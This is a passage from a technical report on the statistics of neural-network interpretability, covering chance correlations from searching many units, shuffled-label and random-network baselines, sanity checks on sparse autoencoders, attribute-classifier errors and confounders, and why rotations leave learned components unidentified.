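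A correlation of 0.5 between a unit's average activation for each animal and the "striped" column is thus 3.5 standard deviations from zero. That would be strong evidence for one unit chosen in advance, but not if a researcher searched 4,096 units and reported the best. The largest of 4,096 independent draws from a bell curve typically lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the search alone would produce a correlation of about $3.6 \times 0.14 \approx 0.5$.

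The bell curve only approximates the distribution of correlations. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact result for independent variables that follow bell curves: $r^2$ has a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$. For $n = 50$, the probability that an unrelated unit has a correlation beyond 0.5 in either direction is about 0.00022, or one in 4,600. Among 4,096 unrelated units, the expected number of such units is 0.9, and the probability of at least one is about 59%. The median of the largest correlation is 0.51 if negative correlations count, and 0.49 if only positive ones do.

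The calculation assumes that the units are independent, that their category averages follow a bell curve and that the 50 animals are independent observations. The labels can have any distribution, so they can be yes/no. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) studies the same maximum when variables that follow a bell curve are compared with a variable that has any distribution.

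The other assumptions hold only roughly. Units in a real layer are correlated, so 4,096 of them give fewer independent chances of a high score, which lowers the maximum expected by chance. But related animals also resemble one another. A unit that responds to the sea will have high activations for all the whales and seals, so 50 animals may be equivalent to only 20 or 30 independent ones, which raises the maximum.

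Skewed activations can push chance correlations much higher. If an SAE latent activates for just one of the 50 animals, and that animal is one of only two with a given attribute, the correlation is 0.70. A latent that activated for one random animal would reach this correlation with that attribute 4% of the time, so a set of thousands of such latents would contain many apparent matches.

Correlations over individual photographs are smaller but have the same problem. If every animal has the same number of photographs, the correlation over all photographs equals the correlation over the 50 averages multiplied by the square root of the share of activation variance between animals. If that share is one half, a correlation of 0.5 over the averages becomes 0.35 over the photographs. Someone who treats AwA2's 37,322 photographs as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 0.005, expect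 the best of 4,096 unrelated units to reach only 0.02, and mistake 0.35 for overwhelming evidence.

Searching more attributes or combining units raises the score that chance alone can produce. With 85 attributes there are 348,160 unit-attribute pairs, and if all were independent, the best chance score would be about 0.6. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) extends the theory to the best combination of several variables chosen from many. In the extreme case, 49 unrelated units and an offset can generally reproduce any 50 labels exactly.

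Zeng's grid is small by comparison, but the toy images offer few distinct cases. If a component's behaviour reduces to 30 numbers, as assumed earlier, correlations for unrelated components would have a standard deviation of 0.19. The largest of 121 independent coefficients would typically be about 0.5, positive or negative, and the largest among the 11 components for any given attribute would be about 0.34. Without the actual coefficients, nobody can tell how far Zeng's strong correlations exceed these values.

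A dispute over units that respond to number shows how small samples can mislead. An earlier study reported that 9.6% of the units it examined in an object-recognition network were selective for the number of items in an image. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the study used just seven images for each combination of number and image type. In its repeat of the same statistical test, the count of selective units fell drastically as the number of images per combination rose from five to 100, and eventually reached zero. With small enough samples, the test also found selective units in a network with random weights.

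### Shuffled labels and held-out categories

The most direct remedy is to measure what chance can do with the actual data. A researcher shuffles the attribute labels, so that "striped" might now apply to the beaver and the blue whale, repeats the entire search through all the units and records the best correlation. Doing this many times gives a chance baseline for the best of the search. If $B$ is the number of shuffles, $T_{\text{obs}}$ the real result and $T^{(b)}$ the best result of shuffle $b$, the p-value is

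$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If four of 999 shuffles match or beat the real result, then $\hat{p} = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005$. Adding one to both counts prevents the test from producing false positives too often. It also means that 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01.

The shuffle must match how people assigned the labels. If they labelled whole categories, it must move labels between whole categories. Shuffling the labels of individual photographs would destroy the link between photographs of the same animal, and almost any unit that responds to some animal more than others would look significant. A correct shuffle leaves the activations unchanged, so it allows for correlated units and skewed activations. It doesn't fully allow for similarities between animals, because it scatters labels that animals such as whales and seals tend to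 share. Shuffling within groups of similar animals would be a stricter test.

Another remedy is to choose the unit on some images and report its correlation on others. A unit that matches "striped" by luck over 50 animals will match it again on new photographs of the same animals, so here too the researcher has to hold out whole categories, for instance by choosing the unit on 25 animals and testing it on the other 25. An unrelated unit's correlation on the held-out animals would then exceed 0.4 only about once in 40 tries. But for a unit that does respond to stripes, 25 animals give a much less precise estimate of the correlation than 50 would.

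The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With an overall error rate of 5%, when one attribute is compared with 4,096 units across 50 categories, a correlation must be above 0.58 or below −0.58. For all 348,160 pairs of units and attributes, the threshold rises to 0.66 in either direction. This correction is stricter than necessary if the units are correlated. It also relies on the same bell curves as the calculation above, so it is a poor choice for SAE latents.

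These remedies test whether a component and an attribute are associated beyond the images at hand, but not whether training contributed to that association. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using the same p-value formula with randomised networks in place of shuffled labels. The researcher applies the whole interpretability method to many networks with random weights and counts how often it produces an explanation that fits as well as the one for the trained network.

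The shuffled-label and random-network baselines can lead to different conclusions. An untrained network still receives the pixels, and a random filter in its first layer may well give more weight to red than to green and blue. Its activation will then be associated with redness, on new images as much as on old ones. Shuffling the labels would confirm that association, but a comparison with random networks might show that it is no stronger than random networks usually produce.

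### Trained and untrained language models

The largest comparisons of this kind come from language models, where the components are usually SAE latents and the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. In one version, they drew every weight at random but kept the average and spread of the original weight matrices. In another, they used the models as they were before training.

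Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE with the automatic naming procedure described earlier. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher. As a control, they fed a trained model pure noise in place of each token, with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the procedure does not give high scores to everything, and the patterns it found in the random models were real.

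However, the latents in the random models responded to simpler patterns. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. A latent that activates only on the word "Tuesday" is very easy to describe and predict, so it can get a high score even if the model has learned nothing. The automatic score measures how predictable a latent is, so it does not capture this difference.

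*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compared trained and untrained versions of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Linear classifiers that read all the activations in a layer, rather than SAE latents, identified attributes such as the topic or language of a text with 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. A probing accuracy in the eighties, though well above chance, can therefore come mostly from information that was already in the input and remained after passing through random weights.

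With small groups of latents, SAEs trained on the real model did significantly better at sparse probing than those trained on the random one. On automatic interpretability they were only slightly ahead. Karvonen and colleagues note that they scored descriptions differently from Heap and colleagues, which may explain part of the remaining disagreement. The two studies also used different model sizes and SAEs. Together, they suggest that testing latents against labelled concepts separates trained from untrained models better than testing how well a description predicts a latent's activations.

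### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language models unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines how strongly each latent activates, and its decoder gives each latent a direction and adds these directions up to rebuild the original activations. On Gemma-2-2B, the best of the partly randomised baselines had an average interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. These scores also come from automatic naming, and guessing would give 0.5. The results were similarly close for sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and for editing the model's factual statements (0.73 against 0.72).

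The SAE behind the 0.87 was only partly random, which makes that result less damning. Its decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine of at least 0.8, but its encoder, which determines the activations, could still learn when each latent should respond. The closest equivalent of a random component is another baseline, in which the encoder's directions were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the activation threshold and the decoder. Only about 30% of that baseline's latents scored above 0.7.

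Even so, such latents did well when researchers could choose among them. For each labelled concept, the sparse-probing test picks the best single latent from 73,728. In one comparison, the SAEs with a random encoder reached 65% accuracy, five points below the fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. "Chance" means something different here than in the 4,096-unit calculation. The test measures accuracy on new passages, so the chosen latent really is associated with the concept, even though its random direction matched the concept only by luck.

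The gaps between trained and random SAEs are small, but over three training runs for each type of SAE, the trained ones were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The claim that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore more accurate about how close the scores are than about which SAEs score higher.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data. They generated activations with 100 entries by adding up about 20 features at a time from a known set of 3,200, in which some features were much more common than others. They then gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally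 common, TopK found nearly every one and the others found almost none. An SAE can thus reconstruct activations fairly well from latents that mostly do not correspond to the features that produced them.

There is much less evidence for vision. Korznikov and colleagues judged images for trained and random SAEs on CLIP by eye, at several levels of activation, and reported no scores. Some trained latents in two of the four layers had clearer themes, while many in the other two were ambiguous. The rotation test on AlexNet is more informative for visual attributes because its score clearly separated the network's own filters from random directions.

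When random components also score high, a learned component's high score does not show that training created a component for the attribute. For example, if random directions in an untrained network reach a correlation of 0.6 with "red", a learned component's correlation of 0.6 is no evidence that the network learned to detect red. The learned component still correlates with redness, so anyone who needs a redness detector can use it.

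The comparison also doesn't show that trained components are meaningless. Two components can have the same score for different reasons, as the single-word latents of the random Pythia models and the more abstract latents of the trained models did. Korznikov and colleagues likewise say their results criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. But a comparison with random directions, which is necessary to test Zeng's claim, is fair only if the random directions go through the same search as the trained components. If the best of 640 meta-components correlates at 0.6 with "striped" on held-out categories and the best of 640 random directions in the same feature space reaches 0.55, nearly all of the result comes from the features and the search.

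## When the attribute classifier measures something else

Comparisons with shuffled labels and random networks can show whether a match might be due to chance, but they don't test whether the attribute values are correct. These values often come from a trained classifier or from crowd workers who disagree. A classifier's errors can make the measured correlation too low or too high.

### Random errors and shared errors

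Let $a$ be a component's activation, $c$ the true attribute value and $\hat{c}$ the classifier's output. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the component, then

$$r(a, \hat{c}) = r(a, c) \times r(c, \hat{c}).$$

Statisticians call this loss "attenuation". Suppose that 10% of images show stripes, and that a classifier detects 80% of them but also reports stripes in 5% of the other images. It labels 93.5% of images correctly, but its output has a correlation of only 0.68 with the true labels. A component with a true correlation of 0.9 would score $0.9 \times 0.68 \approx 0.61$, and a perfect stripe detector would score only 0.68. A researcher who has measured $r(c, \hat{c})$ on a hand-labelled sample can correct for the loss by dividing 0.61 by 0.68.

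That correction is only valid if the errors are independent. Suppose the component and the classifier both respond to grass as well as stripes, and that grass and stripes are unrelated in the probing dataset. The component has a correlation of 0.3 with stripes and 0.8 with grass, while the classifier has a correlation of 0.6 with each. If they have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is

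$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66,$$

which is more than twice the component's true correlation with stripes. Dividing by 0.6 to correct for attenuation would make things worse and give 1.1, an impossible value.

Errors like these can arise if the component and the classifier were trained on the same images, in which the striped animals happened to stand on grass. They can also arise if both use the same backbone, the network that supplies their features, because neither can separate things that those features don't distinguish. Separate networks trained on different images may still learn the same shortcut if it is easier to learn than the attribute. Zeng trained the attribute classifiers separately from the meta-components, but this doesn't guarantee that their errors were independent. A useful check is to take images that people have confirmed have no stripes and test whether the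 component's activation is higher on those the classifier wrongly labels as striped.

### Attributes that occur together

Even perfect labels can mislead when two attributes usually occur together. Suppose that of 1,000 images, 450 show both stripes and strong contrast, 450 show neither, 50 show only stripes and 50 show only strong contrast. The correlation between the two attributes is 0.8. A component that tracks only contrast, with a correlation of 0.9, will have a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ with stripes. That correlation would easily pass a shuffled-label test, because the association is real.

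Partial correlation removes the part of both the activation and A that a straight-line fit on B can predict, then correlates what is left:

$$r_{aA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{aA} - r_{aB}\, r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{aB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}} = \frac{0.72 - 0.9 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.81)(1 - 0.64)}} = 0.$$

When we hold contrast constant, the component's correlation with stripes disappears. When we instead hold stripes constant, its correlation with contrast is still 0.78, so we correctly conclude that the component follows contrast.

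This only works if somebody recorded contrast. Without a column for B, all the researcher has is the 0.72.

The labels for B also have to be accurate. Suppose they come from a classifier whose output has a correlation of 0.8 with true contrast, with independent errors. Attenuation lowers the component's measured correlation with B to 0.72 and the correlation between A and B to 0.64. The partial correlation with stripes is now

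$$\frac{0.72 - 0.72 \times 0.64}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.5184)(1 - 0.4096)}} \approx 0.49,$$

although the component ignores stripes entirely. Controlling for a badly measured confounder removes only part of its influence, and the rest looks like evidence for the attribute.

Finally, if A and B never occur apart, $r_{AB} = 1$ and the formula gives zero divided by zero. This was the problem with the "hands" unit, since only primates had that label. If A and B occur apart in only a few images, the formula gives a number, but it depends almost entirely on those images.

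### Classifiers that learn the companion

Partial correlation can't help if the classifier for A has learned to detect B, because the column labelled A then mostly measures B. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied how this happens in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of attributes and then use those predictions to choose a class. They trained only the first part, an attribute classifier with many outputs.

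Heidemann and colleagues ran their most controlled experiments on computer-generated scenes of two to four objects. The attributes were six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Size, colour and material varied at random. They varied how often the torus and the icosphere appeared together in the training sets, then tested the models on scenes in which the two shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the training correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations.

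When the torus and the icosphere always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. A model that reported an icosphere whenever it detected a torus would have about the same icosphere accuracy. It would be right when a scene contained both shapes or neither, which is the case in 44% of test scenes if they contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, chosen at random.

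By contrast, when cubes and spheres always appeared together, the model learned both badly, with accuracies of 66.1% and 78.4%. Accuracy could also suffer on shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy on cylinders was only 77.2%, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share features that the model no longer learned. Training a separate model for each shape raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 points but did not help with cubes.

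Heidemann and colleagues examined one model that was trained with a torus–icosphere correlation of 0.89 and failed to learn the icosphere. The failure did not show in the model's accuracy on an ordinary test set, where the scenes had the same correlation.

They also trained models on CUB's 112 attributes and on 43 attributes they defined for German traffic signs. For each pair of attributes, they compared accuracy on images with both or neither with accuracy on images with exactly one. On CUB, accuracy on images with exactly one attribute fell as the correlation between the two rose. The gap was largest among strongly correlated pairs, such as "blue forehead" and "blue crown". For traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images for the comparison, so that evidence is weak.

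In one example from CUB, a model still predicted a bird's bill colour, length and shape with high confidence after the researchers erased the bill. For two of these attributes, confidence stayed high even when they erased the head. On traffic signs, erasing the number 1 barely changed the prediction for "number 1", while erasing the number 2 changed the predictions for both numbers. Yet the accuracy comparison had suggested that the model had learned "number 2" badly. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features were involved, which comparing attributes two at a time cannot reveal.

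### Birds with one attribute replaced

Heidemann and colleagues could generate scenes of simple shapes with uncorrelated attributes, but there are no blue jays with yellow crowns to photograph. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic images of birds with substituted attributes like this one, covering 33 species and 32 attributes. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, an image generator tended to produce an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated a second image in parallel, of any bird with a yellow crown, and partly averaged the two calculations during the early steps. A vision-language model filtered out failures, and people checked a sample for each attribute. Volunteers asked to pick the substituted attribute from a list were right 94.0% of the time.

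Bader and colleagues tested bird-attribute models on the 17 substituted attributes that such models usually learn. The models below learned from species-level labels.

| Model | Accuracy on CUB test photographs | Detected the new attribute | Still reported the replaced attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately | 95.9% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained together | 96.1% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
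| Concept embedding model | 77.9% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| One model per attribute | 78.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less than 50% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. This comparison is too harsh, because the new attribute is present in every image. A model that rarely answers "yes" will score near zero whatever it responds to, as the last row shows. A fairer measure would be how much more often a model reports a yellow crown after the substitution than before it, but Bader and colleagues don't give that figure.

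The last column is better evidence. The first model classified these attributes correctly 95.9% of the time on ordinary photographs, but it still predicted the replaced attribute in nearly half of the altered images. One would expect this from a model that identifies the species and predicts the attributes that species usually has. Generated images may also cause model errors in other ways, but volunteers reported the replaced attribute only 3.2% of the time.

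The species-level labels are part of the problem. When they listed one of the 17 attributes as present, the worker who labelled the individual photograph agreed only 57.5% of the time. Even a classifier that reproduced the species-level labels perfectly would therefore be a poor measure of what a given photograph shows. Training on the per-image labels instead did not solve the problem. The best of those models detected the new attribute in 32.8% of images.

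### One network, two probing datasets

The choice of probing dataset can change a component's name even if the labels are good. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to 123 neurons in a network trained to recognise scenes. They used two parts of the Broden dataset, first 19,733 images from ADE20k and then 10,103 images from Pascal. The two runs gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons. One neuron was named "pool table" with the ADE20k images (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with the Pascal images (IoU 0.171).

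Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, for these neurons, the name from the other dataset usually scored below 0.04, the threshold for calling a neuron a detector. Some of the neurons could still be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different part of what they respond to, but the low scores count against this. Differences in how often things appear in each dataset probably matter too. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

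Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained a linear classifier for each of 32 concepts on each dataset, using the same network's features. Both sets of classifiers worked reasonably well, but the two weight vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Although classifiers with nearly orthogonal weights can still give similar outputs, a researcher who compares a component's weights with those of a "dog" classifier could get very different results depending on which dataset the classifier was trained on.

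The study also suggests why attribute classifiers learn shortcuts so readily. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well linear classifiers could learn each attribute in CUB from a standard network's features, and compared this with how easily models learn the species. The median average precision, adjusted as though all attributes and species were equally common, was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. If the species is that much easier to recognise than its wing pattern, training a classifier to report the wing pattern is likely to teach it to recognise the species instead.

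One recommendation is to use a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes the names more relevant to how the network normally operates, but it also preserves coincidences in that data. If the network learned about stripes mainly from zebras, most of the striped things in a similar probing dataset will also be zebras.

### Vision-language models as ready-made classifiers

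With CLIP, researchers can score images for an attribute without training a classifier for it. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors. To measure "red wing", a researcher encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a bird with a red wing" and computes the cosine between its vector and each image's vector. Researchers can compute such a score for any attribute they can put into words, but the score may not measure what the words describe.

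Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, tested CLIP and two similar models on birds. They trained a linear classifier to identify species from the models' attribute scores, then replaced the scores with the true attribute labels. If a "red wing" score measured red wings, the classifier should still have worked. They concluded that the scores were useful for recognising birds but that the classifiers had not learned the combinations of attributes that people use to describe them.

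Bader and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. For each of their altered birds, six CLIP-type models chose between all the options in a group, such as every crown colour, or "none". The models chose the new attribute for between 39.2% and 46.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. They chose the original attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as guessing would. Their errors therefore lean towards what is typical of the species, which would inflate the correlation with any component that recognises the species.

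Colour can cause a similar error. According to *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), CLIP often classifies unusually coloured fruit by colour instead of by type. A component that responds to red could then correlate with CLIP's "strawberry" score without responding to strawberries.

Accuracy also varies greatly between datasets. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares attribute labels from three models with the reference labels of CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d, which contains synthetic images of simple coloured objects. Grounding DINO detects objects from a text description, and LLaVA answers questions about images. Each cell gives precision, the share of the model's positive labels that are correct, followed by recall, the share of true attributes it finds. Both are averaged over attributes.

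| Labelling model | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

All three had their lowest precision on the dataset with the simplest attributes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the cause is the unfamiliar style of image rather than the colours and shapes themselves. CLIP might therefore produce worse labels for figures like Zeng's coloured triangles than for birds.

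A model trained on an attribute classifier's labels can inherit the classifier's errors with little loss in classification accuracy. On CUB, a model trained on CLIP's scores identified species about as well as one trained on human labels (an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.69), although its attribute predictions were much less accurate. A component taken from CLIP, as many SAE latents are, is also likely to share errors with CLIP's text scores, because both depend on the same image encoder.

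Newer chat-style models are better, but still unreliable on fine details. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) turned CUB's labels into questions such as "What is the wing color of the bird?" Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 86.0% correctly for bill length, 65.0% for patterns, 61.2% for colours and 47.2% for shapes (23.5% for tail shape alone). The older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 47.2% on colours and 48.8% on shapes, so colour recognition improved but shape recognition did not. Some of the answers marked wrong must reflect mistakes in CUB's noisy labels, so the figures probably understate the models' accuracy.

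The image features may contain information that text prompts can't extract. Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on LLaVA's features identified aircraft types in satellite images with 94.8% accuracy, while LLaVA itself answered 60.3% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. For attributes, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) spread expert labels from a small part of each dataset to other images with similar feature vectors. Even with expert labels for as little as 1% of the images, the attribute predictions were more accurate than those of models that relied only on a vision-language model's labels. A researcher who wants to use CLIP to measure an attribute should therefore label a few hundred images by hand. The same sample can be used to estimate $r(c, \hat{c})$, which is needed to correct for attenuation, and to find the false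 alarms needed to check for shared errors.

### Balanced images

The confounder example shows a problem with a particular collection of images more than with correlation. If a researcher keeps all 50 images with only stripes and all 50 with only contrast, and picks 50 at random from each of the two larger groups, stripes and contrast are no longer correlated. The component that tracks only contrast then has an expected correlation of zero with stripes, so partial correlation isn't needed. Balanced data also exposed the faulty icosphere classifier, since measuring plain accuracy on uncorrelated scenes was enough to reveal the fault.

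In a fully crossed dataset, every combination of the chosen attributes is equally common, which removes all the correlations between them. This quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added, because ten yes/no attributes have 1,024 combinations, many of which nobody will find in photographs. Balancing also discards data. In the example, going from 1,000 images to 200 raises the standard deviation of chance correlations from 0.03 to 0.07. Weighting the images so that the four groups count equally would keep all 1,000, but the result would still depend heavily on the 100 rare ones.

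Balancing removes only the confounders that someone has labeled. If most of the striped images also show fur, a classifier trained on a set balanced for stripes and contrast can still detect fur instead of stripes.

It also makes labelling errors more damaging. Suppose the stripe labels are perfect but the contrast labels are wrong for 5% of images. About 70 images will then appear to have stripes without contrast, but 22 or 23 of them will actually have both, because 5% of the 450 images with both attributes is a large number compared with the 50 real exceptions. Another 70 will appear to have contrast without stripes, and about a third of those will have neither. In a balanced set built from these labels, a component that tracks contrast perfectly would still have a correlation of about 0.32 with stripes. Having people check only those 140 images would remove most of this error.

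## What theory and data with known factors show

Zeng's training never uses attribute labels, so any match between components and attributes would have to come from the rest of the method. Theorists have studied when this can happen. They use "factors" to mean the properties that vary from image to image, such as shape, colour and position, and they call a set of components "disentangled" if each component follows exactly one factor. Their central question, known as identifiability, is whether the training objective and the data determine the individual components or only the space they span.

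### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose images vary in two independent factors, stripedness $z_1$ and redness $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A network has two components that mix them by an angle $\theta$:

$$a_1 = \cos\theta\, z_1 + \sin\theta\, z_2, \qquad a_2 = -\sin\theta\, z_1 + \cos\theta\, z_2.$$

Each component has a correlation of $\cos\theta$ with its own factor. At 0° that is 1. At 20° it is 0.94, and at 45° it is 0.71, by which point each component is related just as strongly to the other factor. Yet the pair contains both factors in full at every angle, because

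$$z_1 = \cos\theta\, a_1 - \sin\theta\, a_2,$$

and a similar sum gives $z_2$. A classifier that reads both components can therefore detect stripes perfectly at 45°. It only needs different weights.

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that if a network's features are mixed linearly in a way that can be undone, a linear classifier fitted to the mixed features makes the same predictions as one fitted to the originals. The result holds for any number of features, provided the classifier is fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, and the best fit is unique. The paper also cites earlier work showing that many common types of training, including ordinary classification and the contrastive training used for CLIP, determine a network's features only up to such a mixture.

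This is compatible with the rotation test on AlexNet, where the network's own filters matched far more concepts than random directions did. AlexNet sets negative activations to zero one filter at a time. Rotating the filters changes which values are negative, so the next layer receives different information, and training can favour some directions over others. The network adds up meta-components directly to make a classifier, without setting negative values to zero first.

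### Rotating the meta-components

The derivation below is new to this report. It starts from the formulas in Zeng's paper and assumes that the components are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The penalty on inner products pushes the components towards right angles but doesn't guarantee that they get there.

Let $E$ be the matrix whose $N$ rows are the components, and $p$ the class summary. For components of length 1, the cosine scores are $z = Ep/\lVert p \rVert$. The classifier is the sum of the components weighted by these scores:

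$$w = E^\top z = E^\top E\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert}.$$

Now replace the components with rotated ones, $QE$, where $Q$ is any $N \times N$ rotation matrix. Since $Q^\top Q = I$,

$$(QE)^\top (QE) = E^\top Q^\top Q E = E^\top E,$$

and the classifier is the same as before. The new components are also orthonormal, so the formula for the scores still applies.

The step that adapts the scores to the support set makes no difference either. It moves $z$ against the gradient of the loss $\ell$, and because $w = E^\top z$, that gradient is $E\,\nabla_w \ell$. With step size $\alpha$, the classifier changes as follows:

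$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\, E^\top E\, \nabla_w \ell.$$

Again, the components appear only as $E^\top E$. Two sets of components that start with the same classifier have the same classifier after every step.

Zeng calls the remaining term, the orthogonality penalty, a "disentangling regularizer". The printed formula also depends only on $E^\top E$, so rotating the components doesn't change it. This formula may be an error, because the components are the rows of $E$ and their inner products are therefore the entries of $EE^\top$. But even with that correction, if the components are orthonormal, the penalty is zero before and after the rotation. A set of components can therefore have zero penalty even when every component mixes stripes with redness.

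The objective therefore determines the span of the components but not the individual components. The matrix $E^\top E$ projects the class summary onto that span. With 160 components and 640 features, the projection discards most of the dimensions, which could explain why accuracy was lower than with 640 components. With 640 orthonormal components, the projection changes nothing, and the classifier is always $p/\lVert p \rVert$, as in the small example earlier. In Zeng's most accurate configuration, random orthonormal components would therefore do as well as learned ones.

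The result holds exactly only for orthonormal components. Suppose the components are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which are not at right angles, and the class summary is $(1, 0)$. The scores are 1 and 0.6, and the classifier is $(1.36, 0.48)$. Mixing the two components by a 45° rotation changes their lengths, which affects the cosines, and the classifier becomes $(1.14, 0.25)$. If the components are only roughly orthonormal, training could therefore lead to some rotations rather than others. But Zeng gives no reason to expect it to lead to the one that separates stripes from redness.

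A random rotation of the factors can still produce components that correlate substantially with individual factors. With 11 components and 11 independent factors, the best correlation for any given factor averages just under 0.6. Each component is then an exact linear combination of the factors, which is how Zeng describes the meta-components in the toy experiment. That description could be correct even if no single component matches a shape or colour.

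### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered methods that have only images, whereas Zeng's method also has class labels. Their theorem assumes at least two independent factors, with joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. An unknown process then turns the factors into an image.

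The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every factor. For factors that follow bell curves, a rotation is enough, because a round cloud of points looks the same from every angle. For two uniformly distributed factors, one can convert each to a bell curve, rotate, and convert back. Rotating them directly would turn the square they fill into a diamond. With a 45° rotation, the full procedure moves the point $(0.90, 0.50)$ to $(0.82, 0.18)$, and $(0.95, 0.50)$ to $(0.88, 0.12)$. The two original points differ only in the first factor, but the new points differ in both values. The transformed points as a whole still fill the square evenly.

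Suppose a method finds components that match the factors $z$ perfectly. The same images can also be described as the product of the factors $f(z)$, using a process that first undoes $f$ and then draws the image. Both descriptions give every image the same probability, so no number of images can distinguish them. The components match the first set of factors but are completely mixed with respect to the second, and we can't tell from the images which set people would call "stripes" and "redness".

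The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary image-making processes, and they point out that real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. To do so, the method must be built to favor particular solutions, and the data must meet assumptions that make those solutions correct. For instance, if the observed values are linear mixtures of independent factors that don't follow bell curves, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the factors. In the uniform example, it would find the angle at which the diamond becomes a square. Locatello and colleagues mention that extra information can also help, such as the order of video frames, groups of images known to share a factor, or the results of interacting with what is observed.

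Sparse autoencoders rely on an assumption of this kind, that each image needs only a few latents. Even when this assumption is correct, it may not be enough in practice. On the artificial data described earlier, three of the four types of SAE recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features.

Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors. All were variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The models used six training objectives designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed.

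A researcher without labels has no good way to find the runs that happened to produce disentangled models. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilds its images, did not reliably indicate which models were disentangled. Choosing the objective and strength that worked best on one dataset helped little on another. A model chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly selected one in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% if the disentanglement measure also changed.

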